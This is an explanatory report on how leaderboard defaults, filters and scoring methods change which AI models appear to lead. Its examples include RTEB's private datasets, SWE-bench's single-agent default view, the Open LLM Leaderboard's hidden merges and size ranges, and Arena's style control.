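During the January debate, lukemerrick suggested avoiding the filter altogether, for example by giving a separate zero-shot benchmark its own tab. *MMTEB* (2025), the paper on the multilingual version of MTEB, introduced a smaller English benchmark and called it zero-shot. It needs only 2% of the original documents and ranks models in a similar order. But no public benchmark can remain zero-shot for every model, because developers can train on its datasets once they are available.

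His other suggestion, which he considered much more reliable, was to keep the test data secret. The maintainers adopted this idea nine months later in the Retrieval Embedding Benchmark, or RTEB, which tests only search. Hugging Face launched a trial version on 1 October 2025, with its own tables in a new section of the MTEB leaderboard. It started with 20 public datasets and 13 private ones. Only the maintainers can run models on the private datasets, and they have promised not to publish any model trained on them.

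RTEB's tables use a measure called NDCG@10 by default, which rewards a model for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. When a query has exactly one relevant document, the score for that query is

$$\text{NDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\log_2(\text{position} + 1)}$$

if the document is among the first ten, and 0 if it is not. A relevant document in first place scores 1, in third place 0.5 and in tenth place about 0.29. The benchmark then averages over all the queries.

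Visitors can look for overfitting without relying on developers' disclosures by comparing a model's scores on the public and private datasets. If it does much worse on the private ones, part of its public score may come from training on the same or similar data. Hugging Face reported that some models showed a notable drop at launch. In the example above, this comparison could reveal overfitting in model Q, which ranked first under the soft filter.

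A drop can have other causes, though. One reader commented under the announcement that English-only models tended to do worse on the private datasets while multilingual models did better. This may be because seven of the 13 private datasets are labelled German, French or Japanese, compared with three of the 20 public ones (a fourth public dataset covers 18 languages). An English-only model would therefore do worse on the private datasets even if it had never trained on the public data. A visitor would need to compare results within one language to tell whether language or training data explains a drop.

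The maintainers also built some of the private datasets from public material, according to Hugging Face's descriptions. One comes from TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial reports, and another is part of a public programming challenge with questions in Japanese. A developer who trained on those collections could have an advantage on the private tests without knowing it. Even so, the private datasets are a better safeguard than the filter, because a developer no longer gains a place on the table by saying nothing about training data.

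Developers now use their position on these tables to promote new models. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on RTEB for a family of search models. On ViDoRe v3, which tests search through images of documents, the paper claims the lead only "among single-vector retrieval models", which represent each document with one vector. This rank is recomputed for a subset of models, and the paper states the filter used. It also dates the leaderboard standings to 30 November 2026, so readers can tell which version of the table the claim refers to.

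## SWE-bench: a default view restricted to one agent

SWE-bench tests whether AI systems can repair faults in real software. By default, its leaderboard for the 500-task Verified subset shows only models that the SWE-bench team ran inside one simple agent, mini-SWE-agent. Companies and universities have built more elaborate systems around the same kinds of models, and some score higher, but visitors have to change a menu setting to see them.

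### Why an entry is more than a model

The SWE-bench team, based at Princeton and Stanford, created the benchmark in 2023 from 2,294 GitHub issues (problem reports) in 12 Python projects. For each issue, the AI system gets the project's code and the text of the issue and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grading software applies the patch and runs the project's tests. The score is the percentage of issues resolved.

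Some of the original tasks had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers checked the tasks for the Verified subset, which the team made with OpenAI, and three developers reviewed each task.

A language model only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold to act as an agent. In August 2025, SWE-bench (2025) published the code of mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that is little more than a loop. It shows the model the issue and asks for one shell command, a typed instruction that can open, search or edit files. It runs the command, shows the model the output and asks for the next one. The loop stops when the model submits a patch, or after 250 steps or $3 of model costs. By contrast, *Trae Agent* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that generates several candidate patches, discards some and selects one of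 the rest.

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score considerably. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 134 Verified entries on the leaderboard on 30 July 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points, wider than the 8.8-point range across the top thirty entries.

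Some of this variation comes from differences in the teams' skill and effort. One company submitted the same scaffold with the same model three times and resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues, probably because it kept improving the scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, since one team ran all three recent models in three scaffolds on a separate set of 642 tasks. The models' scores varied by 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points across scaffolds. Two of the models scored above 95% in every scaffold, which left little room for differences. Even so, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.3 in two scaffolds and lost to it in the third.

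### The default view and the Agent menu

In July 2025 the SWE-bench team introduced a leaderboard called Bash Only, named after Bash, the program that runs the shell commands. In early 2024, scaffolds had to work around models that repeated failed commands or got the spacing in code wrong. By 2025 models made fewer of these mistakes, and the team wanted to compare them without "a fancy agent scaffold to prop up bad LMs" (SWE-bench, 2025, launch announcement).

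Bash Only was still a separate leaderboard in October 2025, when SWE-bench described the more elaborate systems as "totally valid solutions". Bash Only has since become what SWE-bench calls "the default Verified view", which hides the other systems. According to SWE-bench's guide to Verified, visitors can use the Agent menu to switch to the full list, which covers every kind of system.

The default view shows which model is better when all models have the same tools, which is the comparison a programmer needs when planning to build an agent. A company that wants to buy a finished agent needs the full list, which shows which complete system fixes the most issues.

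### The leaders under each setting

The two settings have had different leaders since Bash Only began:

| Date | Leader with mini-SWE-agent | Leader among all systems |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 65% | Trae Agent with four models, 75.2% |
| 19 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 with high reasoning, 76.8% | Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Opus 4.5, 79.2% |

The gap shrank from about 10 points to 2.4 points, or 12 issues out of 500. In February both results used the same model. Visitors to the default view would have credited Anthropic, which makes the model, but on the full list they would have seen Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code. Sonar (2026) announced its top spot on the "unfiltered" leaderboard and told readers in a footnote to switch the Filters button to "No Filters" to see the result.

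The default view's leader also depends on which models the SWE-bench team has run. Claude Sonnet 4 led at launch, but Claude Opus 4 led by the following month. Willison (2026), *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that OpenAI's best coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was missing, perhaps because outsiders could not yet run it through OpenAI's API. On the full list, developers submit their own results, so a company can enter a system that only it can run.

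Models run with the same agent can still have different settings. Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor, Opus 4.6, by 76.8% to 75.6%, which Willison found interesting. But the chart labelled only the Opus 4.5 entry "high reasoning". If Opus 4.6 used a lower setting, that could explain the gap of six issues.

By mid-2026 the full list was out of date. The entries that Liu and colleagues analyzed dated from 2023 to 2025, and the top score was still 79.2%, shared by two systems. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) reports that the openly available model MiniMax M2.5 resolved 397 issues with a new scaffold, one more than either leader. Newer models did far better even with the simple agent. Vals AI, another testing organisation, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent in its table *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). So a visitor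 who switches to the full list sees the best submitted system, which may be well behind the best one in existence.

### Whether one agent is fair to every model

A shared agent makes the comparison more equal, but it can suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares results on SWE-Bench Pro, another test of software repair. The researchers ran models in Terminus-2, which, like mini-SWE-agent, gives them only a command line. They also listed the scores developers reported from their own tests.

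| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (highest reasoning setting) | 50.5% | 57.7% |

Claude leads by about 6 points in the shared agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by about 4 points in the developers' own figures. Other settings may also have differed, but the researchers also tested GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, where it scored 54.7%. Of the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, "mini" scored 0.9 points higher than "nano" in Terminus-2 but 1.4 points lower in Codex.

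Developers' own agents do not always raise scores, however. In Vals AI's table, GPT 5.5 ranked 19th with mini-SWE-agent, at 82.6%, and 37th with Codex, at 76.4%. The Codex run cost about half as much per task and took about a quarter of the time, so a buyer might still prefer it. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored slightly higher with mini-SWE-agent than with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent.

Older models generally gained more from fuller scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 63.2% with a fuller set of tools. For the newer Gemini 3 Pro, Google's own scaffold added only 2 points. This supports the SWE-bench team's view that better models depend less on their scaffolds, although sources for such figures do not always use the same settings.

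No fixed correction can turn scores from the full list into a ranking of models, because Liu and colleagues found that the better of two scaffolds sometimes depended on the model. It is also hard to check which model a system on the full list used, since only 46% of the Verified entries had a single usable model label. The same model appeared as "claude-sonnet-4" in some entries and "claude-4-sonnet" in others.

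### Who disappears from the default view

In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) examined every entry up to 18 September 2025 on two SWE-bench leaderboards, with 133 entries on Verified and 79 on Lite, a separate 300-task subset that is cheaper to run. They used each entry's files, company websites, papers and LinkedIn posts to work out who had submitted it.

| Submitter of Verified entries | Entries | Highest score |
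|---|---|---|
| Companies | 74 | 76.8% |
| Universities | 42 | 67.6% |
| Universities with companies, or university spin-offs | 13 | 64.6% |
| Open-source communities | 2 | 70.8% |
| Unknown | 2 | 74.6% |

Companies with fewer than 50 employees submitted 33 of the 74 company entries, with a top score of 74.4%. These firms probably lose the most from the default view. Few develop a leading model of their own, so most can show only the scaffold they built around someone else's. Large developers such as Anthropic and Google remain visible because their models appear in the default view anyway. Universities lose less than it appears from the table, because their entries probably include the SWE-bench team's own runs of mini-SWE-agent, which the default view still shows.

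The default view also excludes systems that combine several models, because each row reports one model's score. One such system, which used two Claude models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 76.4% on Verified, 0.4 points below the best entry at the time. The view leaves out finished products too, including coding assistants that programmers can install. On Verified, entries linked to publicly available products had a median score of 55.8%, compared with 39.6% for non-commercial tools.

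Hiding these systems does help readers who want to understand a result. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025), an earlier version of the study, noted that submitters did not have to disclose how their systems worked. In the default view, every model uses an agent whose code is public, so anyone with access to the model can repeat the test.

### The filter that showed no open models

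Visitors can narrow the table further by choosing open-source or proprietary models. In March 2026, anyone who selected Verified, the second version of mini-SWE-agent and "Open source only" got an empty table, even though the team had tested four open models with the current agent: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5.

On 27 March, aorwall (2026), in *Fix open-source filter for mini-SWE-agent-v2 on Verified leaderboard*, traced the fault to an outdated file. The team recorded each model's details in a separate file, and these files correctly marked the four models as open. But the website read from a combined file that nobody had regenerated, which marked them as proprietary. With the corrected data, aorwall expected the filters to show 4 open models and 9 proprietary ones. Regenerating the file also removed a duplicate row for GPT 5.2 Codex. The proposed fix was still awaiting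 approval on 18 April.

All four models had been in the top ten that Willison recorded in February. By those scores, the "Open source only" view should have shown MiniMax M2.5 first with 75.8%, followed by GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. MiniMax M2.5 had tied for second among all models, so someone who needed an open model could have missed one that was a point behind the leader.

The same error also affected the "Proprietary only" filter, which would have listed the four open models among the closed ones. Visitors who see an empty table may suspect that something is wrong, but this table would have looked normal, and a visitor could have taken MiniMax M2.5 for one of the best proprietary models.

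### Why agent versions should not share a column

The SWE-bench team has also changed mini-SWE-agent. The leaderboard lists the version used for each result, and the team warns that results from versions 1.x and 2.x are "not necessarily comparable".

In version 1.x, the model writes its command inside ordinary text and the agent extracts it. If the model writes two commands in separate blocks, or none, the agent returns an error message and the attempt still counts as a step. In version 2.x, the model uses tool calling, a structured format for requesting actions that many developers train their models to use. A model that often got the text format wrong could therefore score higher with version 2.x without being better at repairing software.

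The team also changed the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Version 1.x set it to zero where possible, so the model nearly always chose the most probable next word. Version 2.x uses the provider's default, which can change the score and make repeated runs differ more.

Suppose an older model scored 70% with version 1.x of the agent and a newer one scored 72% with version 2.x. If the older model would have scored 73% with version 2.x, it is the better model, but a table that sorts both results in one column puts the newer model first. Smaller updates, such as from 2.0 to 2.1, should matter much less, because the team uses them only for minor changes.

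Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests on 484 of the 500 Verified tasks, had the same problem. On 12 February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold and test environments and let models read and write more text. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly. Its default graph now shows only results from the new version onwards, so that visitors do not mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in the models. But older models that Epoch AI did not retest are missing from the graph, even if they might have scored well under the new setup.

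## The Open LLM Leaderboard: hidden categories, size filters and row numbers

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard was far larger than SWE-bench's. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page, the company evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards. Users could submit almost any open model that ran on the site's standard software. Some submissions had been trained on the test questions and others were copies of existing models, so the maintainers hid several categories of model by default. At times this removed the highest-scoring models from the first page.

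The leaderboard began when a Hugging Face team tried to compare published models and found that developers had reported scores without reproducible code, often using prompts chosen to favor their own model. The team decided to test every model itself, with the same questions in the same order, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. More than 2 million people visited the site in ten months.

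Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in March 2025. In a 14 March post on the site, burtenshaw listed several community leaderboards that could replace it. The only reason burtenshaw gave was that many groups could share the work of testing models instead of relying on one company. One commenter objected that the replacements mostly covered large providers' models and left independent developers with nowhere to compare theirs.

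### What the default view hid

An early version of the leaderboard had a checkbox for showing models that their developers had deleted from Hugging Face. thomwolf's bug report, *Removing "Show models removed from the hub" crashes the leaderboard*, suggests that the box was ticked by default. Later, the default view hid these models. In *There are too many deleted models*, ddobokki, a user of the Korean version of the leaderboard, argued for the same change there, saying that a deleted model is effectively private and doesn't belong on an open leaderboard.

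The default view also hid flagged models. Hugging Face's *FAQ* describes flagging as a way for users to report unfair results, such as those from a model trained on the test data (contamination) or an uncredited copy of another model. Developers could contest a flag in a public discussion. The maintainer Alina Lozovskaia told InfoQ (2024) that no automatic method of detecting contamination was well established yet, and that users were quick to report suspicious models. So the filter partly depended on which models users had examined.

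Merged models were the most disputed category. A merge combines the weights of several existing models, for example by averaging them, often without further training. In *Merge tags for MoE models*, a user pointed out that hiding every merge would remove the top three models from the default list. A maintainer replied that the default view would hide merges but still show ordinary mixture-of-experts models, which contain several sub-networks and use only some of them for each piece of text.

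In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, the developer gate369 wrote that they had reached first place several times with merges that the default view hid. gate369 also complained that hiding merges alongside flagged and deleted models made the merges look disreputable. A maintainer answered that people were making merges of merges of deleted models, so nobody could tell what data had gone into them. This made accidental contamination likely, and after a few rounds of merging and training, the models often did better on academic tests than in actual use.

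Another user in that discussion, Phil337, had tried many of these models. Merges based on the small model Mistral 7B scored around 76, but Phil337 found them no better than an unmerged version that scored 66.7, and clearly worse than two larger models that scored below 76. Phil337 theorized that every model has a little contamination and that merging adds it together. This is one hobbyist's judgement, but it agrees with the maintainers' observations, and gate369 came to accept that repeated merging was a problem. If they were right, the default view gave a better idea of which model was best than the full table did, although it also hid good merges, including the model Phil337 used most.

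The filter relied on developers to label their merges, so, as with MTEB's soft filter, a developer could keep a merge in the default view by disclosing less. Hugging Face responded by flagging unlabelled merges, which hid them too, but only when somebody noticed them.

A model could also disappear for an administrative reason. In August 2024, CoolSpring reported in *Incorrect hide filters on some models* that the site was hiding two merges as "Deleted/incomplete" although both were still available. The maintainers counted any model without a licence as incomplete, and CoolSpring had not added a licence. Readers who chose to show merges would still not have seen these two. CoolSpring checked the other models listed as unavailable and found only three missing.

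The second version of the leaderboard, launched in June 2024, showed models from lesser-known developers by default, but it had a button that showed only the "maintainer's choice", models from providers the maintainers trusted. Hugging Face had found that people hardly used many of the 7,500 models it had tested, some of which were the product of more than 20 rounds of training or merging. It tested the chosen models first and let users vote on which of the others to test next, so popularity could affect whether a model had any result to show.

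### How size ranges decide who leads a class

Readers could also filter by number of parameters, the individual weights in a model. Someone with one graphics card may only care about the best small model.

In October 2023, spacecowgoesmoo, in *There's still problems with size filters*, complained that new ranges of 3–7 and 7–13 billion parameters had split the most popular class in two. Developers call a model "7B" if it has roughly 7 billion parameters, but the actual figures included 6.74, 6.99, 7.11 and 7.24 billion. Four invented models show the effect:

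| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score | Place with ranges 3–7 and 7–13 | Place with ranges 4–8 and 8–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 3.2 | 52 | 2nd in 3–7 | in neither range |
| X | 6.74 | 63 | 1st in 3–7 | 2nd in 4–8 |
| Y | 7.24 | 66 | 2nd in 7–13 | 1st in 4–8 |
| Z | 12.9 | 70 | 1st in 7–13 | 1st in 8–15 |

X and Y are both 7B models, and Y is better. The first set of ranges puts them in different classes. X leads its class because the only other model there is half its size, while Y ranks below a model almost twice its size. The second set puts X and Y in the same class.

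spacecowgoesmoo proposed ranges like the second set, with boundaries at sizes that few models have. The maintainers then adjusted the ranges to fit standard model sizes better. Such boundaries need occasional revision, because developers may start making models of a size that used to be rare. A developer whose model is just above a boundary could also shrink it slightly to compete in an easier class.

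The filters also had faults. Another user in the discussion sorted the table by HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and found the Falcon-180B models at the top. Switching off any filter, even the one for models of unknown size, made them disappear until the user reloaded the page.

### New benchmarks and a new order

The second version replaced all the benchmarks. By then, models had reached roughly human performance on three of them, and some had trained on data from two others. A formatting rule in one of those two, the mathematics test GSM8K, also penalised wordy models.

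Hugging Face compared the old and new top tens and described five models as relatively stable, including the new leader, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which scored 43.02 to 36.67 for Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct. *Challenging Human-Level Models*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that other models moved by as many as 59 places. Some of these moves corrected earlier errors. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored zero on GSM8K because of the formatting rule but did reasonably well on the new mathematics test. The first ranking covered only models from the maintainer's choice list, so it did not yet show how most of the community's models would do.

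Hugging Face also changed how it averaged the scores. On a multiple-choice test, a model gets some answers right by guessing. The new method gives 0 points for a result at or below chance and 100 for a perfect one:

$$s = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{r - c}{100 - c}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. In Hugging Face's example, models take one test where they write their own answers ($c = 0$) and another with two options per question ($c = 50$).

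| | Written test | Two-option test | Raw average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

A leads on the raw average, but its 52 is barely better than guessing, so B leads after the adjustment. The reversal depends on counting results below chance as zero. Otherwise B would get −20 on the second test and an average of −5, and A would stay ahead. The adjustment also changes how much each test counts, because every point above chance on a two-option test becomes two. Hugging Face's *FAQ* for the second version says the page showed adjusted scores by default but let readers switch to raw ones.

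The order could also change when the maintainers corrected a marking error. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 submissions in February 2025 because the software had rejected some correct mathematics answers for their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places in the overall table.

### The "dynamic ranking" option

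When readers filtered the table, each row kept its rank. To see recomputed ranks, they had to find the "dynamic ranking" option in the table settings.

In December 2024, the company's chief executive, posting as clem, opened the thread *update ranking number when editing filters* to ask the maintainers to make the numbers change with the filters. A maintainer replied that the option already existed, which clem seems to have missed, and that the team would improve the documentation. The chief executive then suggested making the option the default, adding "I think it would help with virality". The maintainers moved the discussion to Slack, a private chat service, and did not post a decision in the public thread.

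clem gave no evidence about virality, but the idea is plausible. The FAQ lists five categories of model by training method. Combined with four size ranges, they would give 20 small tables, and with recomputed ranks each would have its own number 1 for a developer to announce. Developers did care about their position. When the leaderboard closed, a user called Quazim0t0 thanked the team and promised always to remember "getting to #112". Recomputed ranks also suit readers who have already decided on a size.

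However, a result that spreads easily is also more likely to lose its context. If a screenshot of the first few rows leaves out the filter settings, viewers can't tell whether "1" means the best model overall or the best merge under 3 billion parameters. A fixed rank of 240 would show how far the model was from the top of the full list.

Fixed ranks had a weakness on this leaderboard, because the full table included models that the maintainers did not trust. If three contaminated merges had the highest scores and the numbering counted them, the best model in the default view would be number 4. The table could also list one model several times at different numerical precisions, and each extra row would push the models below it down a place. The maintainers could have avoided both problems by numbering the default view once, with one row per model, and keeping those numbers when readers added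 filters. For results that people share outside the site, that would be a safer default than recomputing the ranks each time the filters changed.

### The leaderboards on dataset pages

Hugging Face now puts leaderboards on the pages of individual benchmark datasets. OpenEvals' *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* covered 11 official benchmarks in March 2026, and by October there were 49.

Hugging Face's *Filter Leaderboards by Model Size*, a notice from 20 May 2026, announced that readers could choose a size range on any of these leaderboards and the rankings would "refresh to that bucket". The top three models in each range get a medal. This resembles what clem had asked for, but the boundaries between ranges now matter more because they determine which models get medals. Medals also mean little in short tables. Some of these leaderboards had only 11 entries in October 2026, so if they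 were split into four ranges, all 11 models could get one.

Hugging Face ran every test for the old leaderboard itself. For the new ones, according to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, a dataset page collects scores from files stored with each model. The model's developer can add a score, and anyone else can propose one. An optional token gives cryptographic proof that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a particular testing program, and only scores with a valid token get a "verified" badge. Two neighbouring rows may therefore come from different people using different settings, which is the problem the Open LLM Leaderboard was meant to solve.

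### An audit that found no verified scores

*Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026) reports an audit of these pages from 22 October 2026 by VIDRAFT, a company that develops AI models. VIDRAFT found scores on 44 of the 49 official leaderboards, with 1,108 rows in all, and none of the rows was verified.

VIDRAFT has a stake in the subject. Its FINAL-Bench entries led 11 of the 44 leaderboards, so the audit also publicised its first places. VIDRAFT also sells evaluation, and its *AX-Ray, Finding Causal-Leakage Defects in Two General-Purpose Public Models* (2026) promotes a diagnostic product under the FINAL-Bench name. One finding flatters VIDRAFT, since all 11 of its first-place entries included notes on how it had measured the score, compared with 17 of the 33 from other organisations. But the main finding counts against VIDRAFT too, since none of its 11 leading scores was verified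 either.

VIDRAFT is the only source for the count of zero, but anyone can repeat the count through Hugging Face's public data interface. The figure is plausible because verification takes extra work and scores appear on the leaderboard without it. A score without a badge may still be accurate, and a badge would not show whether the model had trained on the test questions.

Some of the audit's other figures can be checked by calculation. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, FINAL-Bench led by 88.12 to 88.00. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference (its typical random variation) is

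$$100 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.88 \times 0.12}{12{,}032}} \approx 0.42 \text{ points}$$

This matches the audit's figure. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.12-point lead runs from about −0.7 to 0.9, so the test does not establish which model is better. FINAL-Bench's leads on three other leaderboards were also less than half a point.

How a developer counts answers can matter more than such small gaps. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, FINAL-Bench's entry showed a score of 100. The model had answered each problem 16 times, and the score counted only its most common answer. Its average accuracy across all 480 answers was 98.75%, or 6 wrong answers. The best rival scored 97.70. If that score was an ordinary average, comparing the two averages would cut the lead from 2.3 points to about 1.

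## Arena: which score and which category are shown first

Arena's text leaderboard shows every listed model by default, but two other defaults affect which model leads. Arena applies style control, which adjusts scores for the length and formatting of answers, and it ranks models in the "Overall" category, which combines all kinds of prompts.

### How style control works

In August 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on Arena, while Claude models ranked lower than many people expected from using them. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, explained in *Does style matter?* that people vote for how an answer looks as well as for what it contains. A model can win votes with long answers full of headings and lists even if its rival is more often correct.

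Style control adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the length in tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The software then takes four steps:

1. For each vote and each feature $f$, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum: $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, but answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33.
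2. It rescales the features so that their effects are comparable.
3. It finds the model scores and style coefficients that together make the recorded votes most probable.
4. It ranks the models by their scores alone.

The probability that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, the $z$ values are the four rescaled differences in style, and the $\gamma$ values are the style coefficients. When two answers match in length and formatting, the $z$ terms drop out. The adjusted scores therefore estimate how often each model would win if both answers had the same style.

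Suppose two models are compared 1,000 times, and length is the only feature. Model B's answers are usually three times as long as model A's, but sometimes they are the same length.

| Length of B's answer | Votes | Share won by B | B's lead over A in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times A's | 800 | 55% | 35 |
| Same as A's | 200 | 40% | −70 |
| All votes | 1,000 | 52% | 14 |

Without style control, B leads by 14 points. With it, A leads by 70, because A wins 60% of the votes when the answers are equally long. The calculation attributes the other 105 points (35 + 70) to length. This works only because the difference in length varied. If B had always written three times as much, it would be impossible to tell from these votes whether people liked B's content or its length, and the software would have to estimate the effect of length from other models' votes.

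In the real data, length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Assuming LMSYS rescaled each feature by its standard deviation, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation would give a model a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival, while the same advantage in bold text would give it a 50.5% chance. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers contain more lists.

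### How the order changed in August 2024

LMSYS published the ranks before and after the adjustment and showed the effect of controlling for length or formatting alone. Several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
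| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Without style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini shared 6th place. With it, they ranked 4th, 11th and 18th on the same votes. OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest led either way. On hard prompts, a category of more demanding requests, style control moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to joint 1st and GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 11th. The post also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank stayed at 6th, and on hard prompts it rose only from 4th to 3rd.

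A model's rank also depends on which style features the leaderboard controls for. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone and eight when it controlled for formatting alone. The model had probably lost more votes because of its plain formatting than because of its shorter answers, even though length had the larger effect across all models.

### Which score visitors see

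Arena first offered style control as an option and later made it the default for text. The switch probably happened between August 2024 and 14 July 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) starts on the later date and has no entry for it. Style-adjusted scores were evidently the norm by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced an exception for another table. In *Text style control is out of sync* (2026), andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from Arena's published "text style control" data. A staff member added the model, which suggests that the site's main text ranking uses the adjusted scores.

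Arena gives visitors little help in finding the order without style control. The help guide from Arena (2026) explains how to change the category but does not mention style control. In the text table of 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) labels the column simply "Score". People who can program can calculate the scores with and without style control, because LMSYS released its code and Arena has published some of its votes. The 140,000 conversations described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* include the token and formatting counts needed to do this. But they cover only April to July 2025, and few people choosing a model will go to this trouble.

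In August 2025, Arena made an exception for the search table, which ranks models that look up information on the web. It had noticed that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it returned this table to the ordinary Bradley-Terry score while it studied the difference. The text and search tables then used different scoring methods, so a model's better rank on one could come partly from the method.

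### Whether style is part of quality

The main objection to style control is that a longer or better-formatted answer may deserve to win. LMSYS itself noted that working through the steps of a reasoning question can make an answer both longer and better. If people vote for the better reasoning, the regression may attribute some of those votes to length. Style control would then lower the scores of models that write long answers too much, including those whose length is useful.

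LMSYS accepted that its analysis was observational and could not rule this out, and it hoped to run randomised trials. Formatting would be fairly simple to test, because researchers could show the same text with and without headings and bold type. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

Arena's other reply is that style control is meant to separate the parts of people's preferences, which LMSYS wanted so that readers could see the effects of style and content individually. In 2025 LMArena described the leaderboard as a guide to which models people "genuinely prefer", and style control as a way to divide that preference into components such as tone, helpfulness and formatting. This is a good reason to publish both scores but a weaker reason to make the adjusted one the default, because a visitor who sees a single ranking cannot tell how much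 style contributed. The adjusted ranking also leaves out the part of people's preference that is based on style.

The operator also has to decide which features of an answer to control for. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but acknowledged that a positive tone may go with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival voting leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Loading time matters to users but is separate from an answer's content. GPT-5 Chat ranked first on Scale AI's leaderboard on 20 September 2025 and tenth on LMArena the following month. The two sites have different users and prompts, so this gap does not measure the effect of the controls.

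Votes on mathematics support both sides of the argument. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, used two language models to mark the answers to mathematical questions in Arena's data, and kept the 2,143 pairs of answers on which the models agreed. When only one answer was correct, voters who picked a winner chose the correct one 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, so something other than correctness was affecting their votes.

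The most common traits of the answers those voters preferred were conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%), so the voters did not simply favour longer answers. A single coefficient for length averages over people who wanted a quick result and people who wanted an explanation. It can correct for the average preference, but it may be unfair to a model that is good at judging when to be brief.

### What "Overall" combines

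The category menu starts on "Overall". To see the ranking for another category, a visitor has to click "Show Filters", then "Categories", and choose one from the list.

The Overall ranking depends on what Arena's users ask. In LMArena's data from mid-2025, about 37% of prompts counted as hard, 26% involved coding, 12% were creative writing and 7% were mathematics. (A prompt can belong to several categories.) Slightly more than half of the prompts were in English.

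When two models are close, the share of votes in each category can decide which one leads overall. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes on coding and 46% of votes on everything else. If coding makes up 26% of the votes, X wins 49.6% overall and Y leads. If coding's share rises to 30%, X wins 50.2% and takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

Jung and colleagues measured how much rankings differ between kinds of prompt. They grouped the prompts from 135,634 votes on 53 models into 53 topics, then compared the ranking within each topic with the overall one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

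| Topic | Correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | over 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web frontend (the part of a website that users see) | 0.70 |
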